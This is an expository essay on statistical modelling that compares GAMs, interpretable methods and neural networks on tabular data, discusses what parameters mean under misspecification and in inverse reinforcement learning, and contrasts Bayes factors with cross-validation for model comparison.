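Doohan, Kook and Burke (2026), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, collected published comparisons of GAMs and neural networks on the same real data. Their search in November 2024 found 444 papers, of which 143, with 430 data sets, met their conditions, including that a paper report accuracy on data not used for fitting. When a paper tried several versions of a method, Doohan and colleagues used the best one. The original researchers judged the network better on 27% of the data sets, the GAM better on 19%, and the two tied on 9%. They gave no clear verdict on most of the rest.

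Because researchers judge such comparisons differently, Doohan and colleagues also compared the scores themselves, using the three most common measures. RMSE is the typical size of a prediction error. R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For each data set, they took the logarithm of the ratio of the GAM's error to the network's, using 1 − R² and 1 − AUC as the errors for those two measures. Zero is a tie, and a positive number means the network did better. A value of 0.1 means the GAM's error is about 11% larger.

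The results scattered widely around zero on all three measures, with no consistent winner. To look for patterns in the scatter, they fitted the mixed-effects model

Y_ij = β₀ + α_j + X_ij β + ε_ij,

where Y_ij is the log ratio for data set i in paper j. X_ij holds the year, the field, the number of cases, the number of inputs and the size of the network, and ε_ij is noise. The term α_j moves all the results from one paper up or down together, since one team's habits probably affect all its comparisons.

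For RMSE, the estimate of β₀ was 0.11 (standard error 0.28). This estimate is for a small network and a small data set with few inputs, in engineering or computing, in 2011. The 95% interval runs from the GAM having about 36% less error than the network to about 93% more. The difference isn't statistically significant, but an interval this wide is weak evidence that the two models are equally accurate.

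AUC showed the clearest pattern. In 2011, the difference between networks and GAMs was 2.76 more in the networks' favour on large data sets than on small ones, and 2.19 more in their favour with many inputs than with few. These gaps shrank by 0.29 and 0.25 a year, so on the model's linear trends they would have disappeared by about 2020. On small data sets, GAMs did better until about 2017, after which the difference was no longer significant.

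The direction of this pattern is plausible, because a flexible method needs data to find interactions, but the effect is implausibly large. At 2.76 on the log scale, it means that moving from small to large data multiplied the ratio of the two methods' errors by about 16. The AUC analysis had only 111 data sets from 37 papers, and differences between papers made up 97% of the variation that the other terms left unexplained, so the estimates may partly reflect which teams worked on large data. Neither data size nor number of inputs had a significant effect for R². On RMSE, medium and large networks did worse relative to GAMs than small networks did in 2011, but then caught up.

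Most of the networks were also very small. Only 35% of the data sets came with enough detail to count the network's parameters, and the median among those was 21, excluding the input layer. The median data set had 1,400 cases and seven inputs. This is fairly good evidence that someone with a data set of that size loses little accuracy by choosing a GAM over a small network, but it doesn't show how GAMs compare with stronger black-box learners.

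### Choosing among interpretable methods

The accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable model also depends on which interpretable method the analyst picks. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods, nine for predicting numbers and seven for yes–no outcomes, on 216 real data sets. They tuned each method separately for each data set and limited some settings to keep the models readable, for example by allowing decision trees at most six splits in a row.

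On the 137 data sets with numerical outcomes, EBMs ranked first. The second group contained symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula), a GAM built from neural networks, and a regression on powers and products of the inputs. Ordinary linear regression and single decision trees were in the bottom group, so someone who tries only linear regression may blame interpretability for a loss of accuracy that comes from fitting straight lines. On the 79 data sets with yes–no outcomes, EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes did badly, but the other methods overlapped too much to rank.

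Some of the results do show simpler models losing accuracy. Symbolic regression did very well on small data sets but ranked lower as the number of cases grew. Billa and colleagues gave it more time on a subset of the data, which didn't help. Its formulas stayed very short however much data it had, and they concluded that its bias towards short formulas probably stopped it from capturing finer patterns. Interactions seem to matter too. An earlier study had found that the neural-network GAM could beat EBMs, but Billa and colleagues attributed this to that study setting the number of interactions in the EBMs to zero.

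They excluded synthetic data sets, many of which came from exact equations in physics, because these could favour methods that happen to use the right kind of formula. That makes sense for a general ranking, but it removes the cases where a structured model would be most likely to do well. They also included no black-box learner for comparison, so we can't tell from their results how much accuracy, if any, is lost by choosing an interpretable model.

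### Networks that have practised on simulated tables

For many years, gradient-boosted trees such as CatBoost were the strongest methods for tabular data. They add decision trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. A tabular foundation model is instead one large neural network trained in advance. A user gives it a whole table with some outcomes missing, and it predicts those outcomes in a single pass without refitting.

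Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, compared such networks with older methods on loan data. Across 14 data sets on whether borrowers default, a network called TabPFN-3 had the highest average AUC, at 0.764, while CatBoost, the best of the older methods, had 0.750. This means that TabPFN-3 would correctly rank about 14 more of every 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one reliable borrower. On seven data sets about the share of a defaulted loan that the lender loses, its average R² was 0.537 against 0.487. The researchers tuned CatBoost for each task but did not tune TabPFN-3.

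Side experiments compared simple regression with the other methods, all on their default settings. They used logistic regression to predict default and linear regression to predict losses.

| Prediction task | Regression | CatBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, 750 loans (AUC) | 0.673 | 0.677 | 0.700 |
| Default, 15% of borrowers defaulting (AUC) | 0.716 | 0.770 | 0.783 |
| Default, 0.25% of borrowers defaulting (AUC) | 0.689 | 0.683 | 0.718 |
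| Share of loan lost, 130 loans (R²) | 0.169 | 0.325 | 0.449 |

Logistic regression was about as good as CatBoost when there were few loans or very few defaults, but much worse when there were more defaults to learn from. It did worse than TabPFN-3 in every case. Some of this deficit may come from modelling each input's effect as a straight line on the log-odds scale, where a GAM would fit a curve, and some from leaving out interactions. Baesens and colleagues tested no GAM or EBM, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributes. Rudin proposed that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task, and a bank choosing TabPFN-3 would need that comparison.

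AUC measures only how well a model ranks borrowers by risk. A bank that sets aside money for bad loans also needs an accurate estimate of the overall default rate. Logistic regression estimated this best, coming within 0.1 percentage points of the actual rate on average. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on all 14 data sets, by an average of 1.4 points, and CatBoost predicted too many by an average of 1.3 points. Banks can correct such errors with a separate calibration step.

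### A structured prior inside a black box

TabPFN's developers train it on data from structural causal models, which are sets of equations that compute each variable from its causes and random noise. One such model might draw an income at random, compute debt from income, and compute default from both. The training program creates random models whose variables have no meaningful names and generates a table from each. It then hides some of the outcomes and adjusts the network to predict them from the rest of the table.

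Write φ for one of these random models, D for a table with known outcomes, x* for a new case and y* for its outcome. A Bayesian who used the training program's random choice of φ as a prior would predict with

p(y* | x*, D) = ∫ p(y* | x*, φ) p(φ | D) dφ.

After training on millions of simulated tables, the network can approximate in one pass the average prediction of all the causal models, with more weight given to those that fit the table. Computing this average directly would be infeasible for a large family of models. Baesens and colleagues note that the approximation can be trusted only for tables that resemble the simulated ones, and that loan data may differ from them.

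So ideas about structure can make a black box more accurate. The user still doesn't get a structured model, because the network returns predictions without a causal graph, and its weights have no named parts. The simulated equations express general assumptions about tables, such as that variables often have a few causes each, and nobody designed them to describe lending. It is also unclear how much of the accuracy comes from the prior. Mitra, another network trained on simulated tables, came last of 27 methods at predicting losses, and the networks differ in so many ways that Baesens and colleagues could not isolate the cause.

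### Images, text and sound

The case for interpretable models on tables depends on each column meaning something on its own, and a single pixel doesn't. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of white crosses on black, black crosses on white, white circles on black and black circles on white, all in fixed positions. Every pixel is white in half of the crosses and half of the circles, so only combinations of pixels distinguish the two shapes. A GAM with one curve per pixel would learn flat curves and give every picture an even chance of being a cross, even though a person could easily tell the shapes apart.

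Sound has the same problem. If a recording of a steady tone starts half a cycle later, every reading changes sign but the tone sounds the same. Words do have meanings of their own, so a model that adds up word counts can often distinguish a sports report from a recipe, but it can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog" because their word counts are the same.

Deep networks solve this by learning their own intermediate features, and they are far ahead in these areas. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there. She maintains that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy, for example by having a model classify a case by its resemblance to earlier ones. Users can look at those earlier cases, but they may not know what the resemblance is based on if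 a neural network computes it. Requiring a model to use named concepts can reduce accuracy, as it did for Espinosa Zarlenga's leak-free bird classifier.

People can sometimes supply the meaningful inputs themselves, as Breiman did with his yes–no questions about mass spectra.

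## What do the parameters mean when the model is wrong?

People who fit structured models usually want to learn something from the parameters, which is harder if the model misdescribes the process behind the data. Jacob Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* gives three examples of people seeking answers that the data doesn't directly contain: a scientist testing a theory, an economist predicting the effects of an untried policy, and an AI developer trying to learn what expert drivers value from how they drive.

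### What a misspecified model converges to

A model is well specified if some setting of its parameters matches the true process, and misspecified if none does. With enough data, fitting a well-specified model recovers the true setting, provided the parameters are identifiable. A misspecified model has no true setting, but the fit still settles on particular values. *On the role of parameterization in models with a misspecified nuisance component* (Battey and Reid, 2024) traces the theory of what these values are to David Cox.

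Write m(y) for the true probability of an observation y, and p(y | θ) for the probability that the model gives it. Maximising the likelihood means maximising the average of log p(y | θ) over the data. As the data grow, that average approaches its expected value under the true process, written E_m[log p(y | θ)]. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a model is from the truth, is

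KL = E_m[log m(y)] − E_m[log p(y | θ)].

Since θ appears only in the second term, the parameters that maximise the expected log-likelihood also minimise the divergence. The divergence is zero if the model matches the true process and positive otherwise.

In a regression, the average also runs over the inputs. If the model is well specified, a single θ makes the divergence zero at every input, so it is the best choice whichever inputs are common. If the model is misspecified, different values of θ do better at different inputs, so the best θ overall depends on how often each input occurs.

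Steinhardt illustrates this by fitting a straight line to a curve. Suppose the true relationship is y = x², with x uniform on [a, b]. If the model assumes normally distributed errors with fixed variance, minimising the divergence is the same as minimising the squared error, and the slope of the best line is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. If x = c + u, where c is the midpoint of the range and u is symmetric around zero, then x² = c² + 2cu + u². The u² term is uncorrelated with u, so the slope is 2c, or a + b.

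On [0, 1] the best line for y = x² is x − 1/6, which is never more than 1/6 away from the curve. On [1, 2] it is 3x − 13/6. At x = 3, where the true value is 9, the first line predicts about 2.8 and the second about 6.8. If an analyst reports that "y rises by 1 for each unit of x", that slope depends as much on the range of the data as on the relationship between x and y.

This differs from overfitting, which happens when a flexible model follows the noise in a small data set. More data fixes overfitting, but here a million more points on [0, 1] would only bring the estimated slope closer to 1. One reader of Steinhardt's essay traced such errors to data that are plentiful but not varied enough. More varied data would help someone notice the curve, but a straight line would still be the wrong model, and its slope would change from 1 to 2 when fitted on [0, 2].

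Another reader replied that a capable learner would try shapes other than a line and soon find the quadratic. That reply works here because the curve is visible in the data. It helps less when the model leaves out something that nobody recorded, or when the quantity of interest is unobserved.

### Unrecorded weather

Steinhardt's second example is a model of which drinks people buy. Its inputs include the price and attributes of each drink, and its latent variable is utility, a measure of how much a consumer values a drink. People prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the data do not include the temperature.

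Suppose a cold drink's utility is 3 higher than a hot drink's on warm days and 1 lower on cool days, and the chance of buying the cold drink is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the cold drink's utility minus the hot drink's. People then buy the cold drink 95% of the time on warm days and 27% of the time on cool days. If half the days are warm, cold drinks make up 61% of sales. A model that leaves out temperature and uses a single gap fits that share exactly with a gap of 0.45, although the true gaps average 1. Steinhardt lists this as one possible distortion, in which the fit moves the utilities closer together so that random noise can account for choices that the weather caused. The fit may instead become less certain about each consumer's utility.

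The inferred utility of another input can also include the weather's effect. Suppose the shop discounts cold drinks on warm days only, and customers don't care about the discount. A model that includes the discount can correctly predict 95% on discount days and 27% on the rest, but its parameters imply that the discount is worth 4 units of utility. If the shop then offers the discount on a cool day, the model predicts that 95% of customers will choose a cold drink, but only 27% do.

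Steinhardt calls it "a notational sleight of hand" to assume that a latent variable is a person's utility because the modeller named it that. Wentworth makes the same complaint about labels, but in Steinhardt's case the wrong label has practical consequences. Steinhardt's more serious example is timber auctions, where economists infer how much bidders value the timber and use that to predict what they would bid under different rules.

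### Inferring what people want

Inverse reinforcement learning is a set of methods for inferring an agent's preferences from its actions, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high total reward. In a companion essay, Steinhardt and Evans note that Stuart Russell and others have proposed inverse reinforcement learning as a way for AI systems to learn human values. These values are a latent variable, so inferring them requires a model of how people act on what they want.

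The usual model is Boltzmann rationality, which gives the probability that a person in situation s takes action a as

P(a | s) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s, b)).

Q*(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over all available actions b. In this total, a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. The parameter β controls how reliably the person picks better actions. With two actions worth 1 and 0, the person picks the better one 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and over 99% at β = 5. The drinks model above is the same formula with two actions and β = 1. Developers also use it to train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers.

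This model treats people's mistakes as random, with serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, but real mistakes are often systematic. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A model that assumes the person knew the opening hours would imply that they wanted a walk rather than a drink. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, an algorithm that does not account for forgetting may infer that they enjoy resetting passwords.

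Their most detailed case is Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and does it on the last. The reward for finishing shrinks slightly each day, so a rational person who thinks the task worth doing does it at once. Someone who gives too much weight to the present may delay. Suppose the work costs 1, finishing brings a reward of 3 later, and Alice counts everything after today at half its value. Working today is worth −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 to her, while working tomorrow is worth (−1 + 3)/2 = 1. She therefore puts it off every day until the last, when the only alternative is to get nothing.

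Steinhardt and Evans fitted two models to Alice's choices. The first assumed that she was rational apart from random noise. After she had put the task off for six days, this model assigned a very high probability to the task mattering less to her than the effort. When she finally did the work, the estimate returned to about where it had started, because the model now attributed the whole sequence to noise. The second model allowed for the possibility that she overweighted the present, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the task.

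Accurate prediction does not guard against such errors. If someone does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100, a model in which they enjoy boring work is right 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal but has a few details wrong could easily score lower. Steinhardt and Evans think it reasonable to object that finer detail, such as how the person goes about the work, would favour the right explanation. But they point out that language models that made no use of grammar had long been better at predicting the next word than models built on the tree structures that linguists describe.

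### Preferences and irrationality

Alice's case suggests that an analyst should learn a person's biases and preferences together. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that behaviour alone can't separate the two. The paper describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation). An observer sees only the policy p(R).

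Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because some planner maps one to the other. A woman who buys coffee every morning may like coffee and plan sensibly, want nothing at all and follow a fixed routine, or hate coffee and always choose what she likes least. Watching her in more situations doesn't help, because each explanation can fit whatever she does. Without further assumptions, whatever an assistant does for her, its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss under some reward function compatible with her behaviour.

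Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Every compatible pair of planner and reward function determines the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The account in which the woman wants nothing is almost as simple as the policy, because its planner is just the policy. A realistic account has to describe her tastes and biases separately, which takes a longer program. For any realistic account, there is also another of about the same length that reverses both the reward function and the planner. Program length depends on the programming language, so they argue only that these results hold for reasonable languages.

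The two versions of factor analysis that fit the same test scores made the same predictions about pupils, but an assistant that acted on the reversed account of the coffee drinker would work against everything she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst has to add "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong. They note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that they share some such assumptions.

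*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes one way to supply them. Researchers first record how people behave on tasks where the reward is known, then train a system to map behaviour directly to rewards. Earlier researchers similarly estimated a driver's skill by assuming that the driver does not want to hit obstacles. The approach still relies on people making the same kinds of mistake on tasks where the reward is unknown.

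### How large an error does a small mistake cause?

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors in a standard behavioural model are harmless, assuming unlimited data. If the analyst assumes that people always act optimally, even slight errors are not harmless. Assuming Boltzmann rationality leaves more room for error, because the inferred reward function has the same best policies as the true one as long as the person takes every action at least sometimes and takes the best ones most often.

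Ranking all policies correctly is harder, and a Boltzmann-rational model can then be wrong only about β. An overall error in β does no harm because doubling β and halving every reward leaves the person's behaviour unchanged, and halving the rewards doesn't change the ranking of policies. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β between a person's judgements, so that those more likely to reflect a bias count for less.

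Skalse and Abate also found that the guarantee fails if the discount rate is wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) later showed that even a small error in the rate may not lead to similar policies, contrary to what they had expected. It measured the distance between reward functions on a scale where 0 means they rank all policies the same way, 0.5 means they are roughly unrelated, and 1 means they rank policies in opposite ways. However small the error in the discount rate, for some true reward functions the distance to the inferred one can be about 0.5 or more.

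The reason is that large rewards at different times can nearly cancel. Suppose a woman can pay 90.5 now to receive 100 a year later, and her discount rate is 0.90. The investment is worth 90 − 90.5 = −0.5 to her, so with β = 1 she makes it 38% of the time. An analyst who knows about the 100 but not the cost, and assumes a rate of 0.89, infers from the 38% that the cost is 89.5, because 89 − 89.5 = −0.5. An assistant that used this cost with her real discount rate would value the investment at +0.5 and recommend it. If the sum had been 10 instead of 100, the same error would have changed the value by only 0.1 and left the advice unchanged.

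Mistakes about an action's outcomes cause the same problem. A bet with an even chance of winning or losing 1,000 has an expected reward of zero, but if the chance of winning is 51%, the expected reward is 20. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that most behavioural models are vulnerable to both kinds of error.

The 2024 analysis by Skalse and Abate also covers small errors in the observed behaviour. At β = 1, a person who prefers one action by 0.01 takes it 50.25% of the time, and a person with the opposite preference takes it 49.75% of the time, so opposite preferences differ by only half a percentage point in behaviour. Both preferences are weak, though, and the distance measure does not account for preference strength.

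Skalse and Abate acknowledge that these are worst-case results. A single badly behaved reward function is enough to break a guarantee. An analyst who could rule out implausible reward functions, such as those with huge rewards that almost cancel, might restore it. The theorems don't show that a typical inference goes badly wrong. But an analyst can't rely on a nearly correct behavioural model to give nearly correct preferences, and Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will build a perfectly correct model of human behaviour.

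Researchers continue to add missing features of human behaviour to the standard models. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Boltzmann rationality describes an inability to choose well, not learning. The paper therefore lets the agent begin with wrong estimates of its own rewards, and assumes that their error, averaged over all steps so far, shrinks towards zero.

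### Predictions in many conditions

Steinhardt proposes that, when a model is wrong, we look for good parameter values instead of true ones. He would call a value good if it predicts well in many different conditions, including ones that could have occurred but didn't. For drinks, these would include a discount on a cool day, when the false utility would give wrong predictions. Any aspect of a latent variable that would affect observations in one of these conditions then has to match reality.

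The standard is demanding, and no slope for the straight line meets it, so the analyst knows to replace the model. The conditions also have to include interventions because, as one reader pointed out, the eye colours of two siblings are correlated almost everywhere, although neither causes the other. A bigger difficulty, which Steinhardt admits, is that it is unclear how to train a model for conditions that nobody has observed. The test also cannot solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because someone who likes coffee and plans well behaves the same in every condition as someone who hates it and plans as badly as possible.

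### Estimates that survive a wrong model

Another approach is to accept that the model is wrong and make sure that the one number of interest still has a meaning. Suppose we fit a straight line to y = x² over [a, b]. The curve has slope 2x at each point, which averages a + b over that range. The fitted line also has slope a + b, so its slope is the curve's average slope even though the relationship isn't linear.

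Sometimes a parameter keeps its true value even when the rest of the model is wrong. Battey and Reid study pairs of twins, one treated and one not, and ask how much faster the treated twin recovers. In pair i, recovery times follow exponential distributions with rate γᵢψ for the treated twin and γᵢ/ψ for the other, so treatment multiplies the rate by ψ². γᵢ represents what the twins share, such as their genes. An analyst has to assume a distribution for the γᵢ across pairs, and usually picks a gamma distribution because it makes the algebra easy.

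With unlimited data, the estimate of ψ is correct even if the assumed distribution of the γᵢ is wrong. If y₁ is the treated twin's time and y₀ the other's, then ψy₁ and y₀/ψ both have rate γᵢ, so they are interchangeable. The terms that push the estimate up therefore balance those that push it down on average, whatever the true distribution of the γᵢ. Battey and Reid give general conditions for an estimate to remain correct in this way, which an analyst can sometimes check without knowing the true process. The conditions require ψ to mean the same thing in the true process and the model. Even when they hold, the usual formulas for the estimate's uncertainty may be wrong.

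Semiparametric models leave part of the relationship unspecified. In a set of slides, Reid, in *Models and parameters*, gives the example

E(Y | T, x) = βT + ω(x),

where T is 1 for treated people and 0 for others, β is now the effect of treatment, and ω can be any function of a person's other characteristics x. A black-box learner can estimate ω. The model is still wrong if treatment helps some people more than others, because then no single β exists.

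Reid describes an "assumption-lean" remedy by Vansteelandt and Dukes, who define the target without the model, as a weighted average of the treatment's effect at each x. The weight is π(x)(1 − π(x)), where π(x) is the chance that someone with characteristics x receives the treatment. The average equals β if the model is right and still has a definite meaning if the model is wrong.

Suppose a treatment raises a health score by 2 in young patients and by 10 in old ones. The two groups are the same size, and doctors treat half of the young patients but only a tenth of the old ones. The weights are then 0.25 for the young and 0.09 for the old, and the estimate is (0.5 + 0.9)/0.34, or about 4.1. If doctors start treating half of the old patients too, the estimate rises to 6, even though the treatment's effects haven't changed. Like the slope of the line, the estimate depends on the conditions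 that produced the data. One criticism Reid lists is that policymakers may care more about the average effect across everyone, which is 6 in both cases.

### A readable part and a neural part

A semi-structured model adds a neural network to a readable formula. With one input, its prediction might be βx + ν(x), where β is a coefficient that people want to interpret and ν is a network that captures whatever the line misses. The trouble is that a flexible network can represent a line too. For any number k,

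βx + ν(x) = (β − k)x + (ν(x) + kx),

so the network can absorb as much of the linear effect as it likes without changing a single prediction. If y = x², a fit with β = 0 and ν(x) = x² is perfect, and so is one with β = 5 and ν(x) = x² − 5x.

*LiD-GLM* (Splittgerber, Koenen and colleagues, 2026) adapts post-hoc orthogonalisation to prevent this. After training, the method finds the part of the network's output that a linear function of the inputs can reproduce, moves it into the readable coefficients, and subtracts it from the network. On [0, 1], the best line through x² has slope 1, so the first analyst's β changes from 0 to 1. The best line through x² − 5x has slope −4, so the second analyst's β changes from 5 to 1.

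Orthogonalisation makes the coefficient identifiable, but the coefficient still depends on the training data. On [1, 2] the same procedure gives β = 3. The hybrid predicts the curve well within the data's range, but its readable coefficient is the same as the straight line's.

Splittgerber and colleagues also limit how far the network can depart from the formula. Their network adjusts each input before the formula uses it, so with one input the prediction is β(x + ν(x)) plus a constant, where ν(x) is the adjustment. They cap how fast ν can change (a Lipschitz bound), which limits the slope of the prediction. With a cap of 0.5, the slope is always between 0.5β and 1.5β. A cap of zero gives back the original formula, and a looser cap allows a better fit but makes β less informative. With several inputs, raising an input that has a positive coefficient can still lower the prediction, because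 the network may use that input to adjust the others.

da Silva, Cancho and Suzuki (2026), in *Generalized Neural Distributional Regression*, instead give the two parts different inputs. A hospital might put age and blood pressure into the readable part and a scan into the network. This protects the coefficient for age only if the scan doesn't reveal age. If a network can estimate a patient's age from the scan, it can absorb the effect of age as before.

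## How is a model's structure tested against data?

A model with the wrong structure can still give precise parameter estimates, so anyone who wants to interpret the parameters has to test the structure. An analyst can compare the model with alternative models, or work out what must be true of the data if the model is right and check whether it is.

### A hundred coin tosses

An analyst can apply Bayes' rule to whole models as well as to parameter values. For a model with parameters θ, the probability of the data is then an average over the prior on θ:

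p(data | model) = ∫ p(data | θ, model) p(θ | model) dθ.

Statisticians call this the marginal likelihood. The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor. *Stochastic Bayes factors* (2026) explains that multiplying the prior odds by this factor gives the posterior odds.

Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times and counts the heads. We can compare a model in which the coin is fair with one in which it has an unknown chance θ of landing heads, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. The fair model gives k heads a probability of C(100, k)/2¹⁰⁰, where C(100, k) is the number of ways to place k heads among 100 tosses. Integrating over θ in the other model gives each of the 101 possible counts a probability of 1/101. The results below assume equal prior odds.

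| Heads | Probability if fair | Probability if bias unknown | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0796 | 0.0099 | 8 to 1 for fair |
| 60 | 0.0108 | 0.0099 | About even |
| 70 | 0.0000232 | 0.0099 | 427 to 1 for biased |

The flexible model's marginal likelihood averages over every θ, and most values, such as 0.2 or 0.9, make 60 heads extremely unlikely. The fair model can therefore come out ahead, even though θ = 0.6 makes that count 7.5 times as likely as a fair coin does. If the analyst compared only the best-fitting values, the fair model could never come out ahead, since the flexible model can always choose θ = 0.5.

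Each model has a total probability of one to spread over the possible counts. The fair model puts 96% of it on counts from 40 to 60, and the flexible model puts only 21% there. A model that allows for almost any result can't give a high probability to the one that happens, so the flexible model's extra parameter needs no separate penalty. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) cites David MacKay's comparison of Bayes factors to a quantitative Ockham's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler of two workable explanations.

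### Wolf's dice

In the mid-nineteenth century the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and wrote down every result. Jaynes inferred the shape of these dice from the results, and Wentworth reworked the example in *Wolf's Dice*. The white die showed a one 3,246 times, a two 3,449, a three 2,897, a four 2,841, a five 3,635 and a six 3,932. A fair die would show each face about 3,333 times, with a standard deviation of about 53, so threes and fours were much too rare and sixes much too common.

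Jaynes suggested two physical causes. First, a craftsman can easily cut a square, but it is harder to make the third dimension match. If the die is too long along one axis, the two faces at the ends of that axis will come up less often than the other four. Second, the maker digs six pips out of one face and only one out of the opposite face, so the six side is lighter and the die tends to land with the six on top.

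Wentworth turned these ideas into models, with a uniform prior on each free probability, and calculated how probable each one makes Wolf's counts.

| Model of the white die | Free probabilities | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0 | About 10⁻⁷⁰ |
| Uneven 1–6 axis | 1 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵⁹ |
| Each pair of opposite faces has its own probability | 2 | 1.7 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| Uneven 3–4 axis | 1 | About 8 × 10⁻²⁹ |
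| Every face has its own probability | 5 | About 4 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Uneven 3–4 axis; pips separate 1 from 6 and 2 from 5 | 3 | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Uneven 3–4 axis; pips separate 1 from 6 | 2 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The five-parameter model makes the counts around 10⁵⁰ times as likely as the fair model does, so even someone who initially thought a fair die a thousand times more plausible would have to reject the fair model. Most of the improvement comes from the 3–4 axis alone. A model that gives every pair of opposite faces its own probability is strictly more general than one that varies only the 3–4 axis, but its marginal likelihood is about 50 times lower, because the extra freedom captures little and spreads the model's predictions over more possible outcomes.

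In the best model, threes and fours are equally likely, and so are twos and fives. Ones and sixes together are as common as twos and fives together, but the pips can make ones more or less common than sixes. The five-parameter model can reproduce any probabilities that this one allows, but comes out about 6,000 times worse. Adding a pip effect for twos and fives doesn't help either. If the two best models start with equal odds, the larger one ends up with a probability of about 14%. Wentworth guessed that a model tying the size of the effect to the number of pips would beat both.

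After 20,000 rolls, the best model and the five-parameter model make almost the same predictions about the next thousand. But the best model also implies that the distance between the three and four faces should be slightly greater than the die's other two dimensions, which someone could check with calipers. The five-parameter model implies nothing about the die's shape.

### Cross-validation

Machine-learning researchers would normally choose between such models by cross-validation. They fit each model to part of the data, score its predictions on the rest, and repeat this with different splits. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each observation takes a turn as the test set, and the score is

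Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | all the other observations).

In *Cross-Validation vs Bayesian Model Comparison*, Wentworth simulated up to 10,000 rolls of a 100-sided die and compared two models. One assumed that every face was equally likely, and the other learned each face's frequency from the rolls. When he made half the faces three times as likely as the rest, cross-validation and the marginal likelihood both favoured the model that learned the frequencies. When the die was fair, the marginal likelihood increasingly favoured the fair model as the rolls accumulated, but the cross-validation score hardly changed.

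The score levelled off because the learned frequencies approached one in a hundred, so the two models made nearly the same predictions. Each learned frequency is still slightly wrong, but the average error per roll shrinks about as fast as the number of rolls grows, so the total error stays about the same. Wentworth put the long-run average of the difference at roughly zero. A standard approximation gives about 50 units of log likelihood in the fair model's favour at both 2,000 and 10,000 rolls, or half a unit for each of the 99 free frequencies. Over the same range, the fair model's advantage in marginal likelihood grows from about 110 units to about 190.

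The two methods give each prediction different information. The probability of a whole data set is a product of predictions made one step at a time:

p(y₁, …, yₙ) = p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) · …

The model with unknown bias gives heads an even chance on the first toss. If that toss lands heads, the model gives a second head a probability of two thirds, so it gives a tail a lower probability than the fair coin does. Poor early predictions stay in the product however well the model predicts later. Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each toss from all the others, including later ones. If half of 100 tosses are heads, the model gives each held-out result a probability of 50/101, compared with 1/2 for the fair coin. Read as odds, the cross-validation score favours the fair coin by only 1.01¹⁰⁰, or 2.7 to 1, while the marginal likelihood favours it by 8 to 1. With 5,000 heads in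 10,000 tosses, the marginal likelihood favours the fair coin by 80 to 1, but cross-validation still favours it by 2.7 to 1.

### The dispute over what to compare

Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018), in *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, proved that this ratio never gets much higher. As the number of evenly split tosses grows without limit, the ratio approaches e (about 2.72), which gives the true model a weight of e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.731. They thought that perfect, unlimited evidence for a simple model should give it unlimited support. With some priors, its support falls as perfectly balanced tosses accumulate, because the extra data bring the flexible model's predictions closer to those of the simple one.

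In *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"* (2018), Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues replied that they had never recommended turning the scores into weights in this way without allowing for uncertainty about future data. They also rejected the assumption that one of the candidate models is true, which they think almost never holds. They saw little difference between reporting that the coin is fair and that it has an unknown bias very close to zero. For prediction, they would usually choose the larger model, provided it has passed its checks, because it is less likely to understate the uncertainty.

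They recommended stacking instead, which weights the models so that their mixture best predicts the held-out data. In *Rejoinder*, Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019) responded with an example of 20 coin tosses, ten of them heads. They split the unknown-bias model into three models, with θ below 0.25, between 0.25 and 0.75, and above 0.75. The middle model has a posterior probability of 0.99, but it gives each held-out toss a probability of only 0.479, because removing a head leaves nine heads in 19 tosses, which makes tails slightly more probable under the model. An equal mixture of the two extreme models gives each toss 0.498, so stacking assigns each of them a weight of one half and the middle model a weight of zero.

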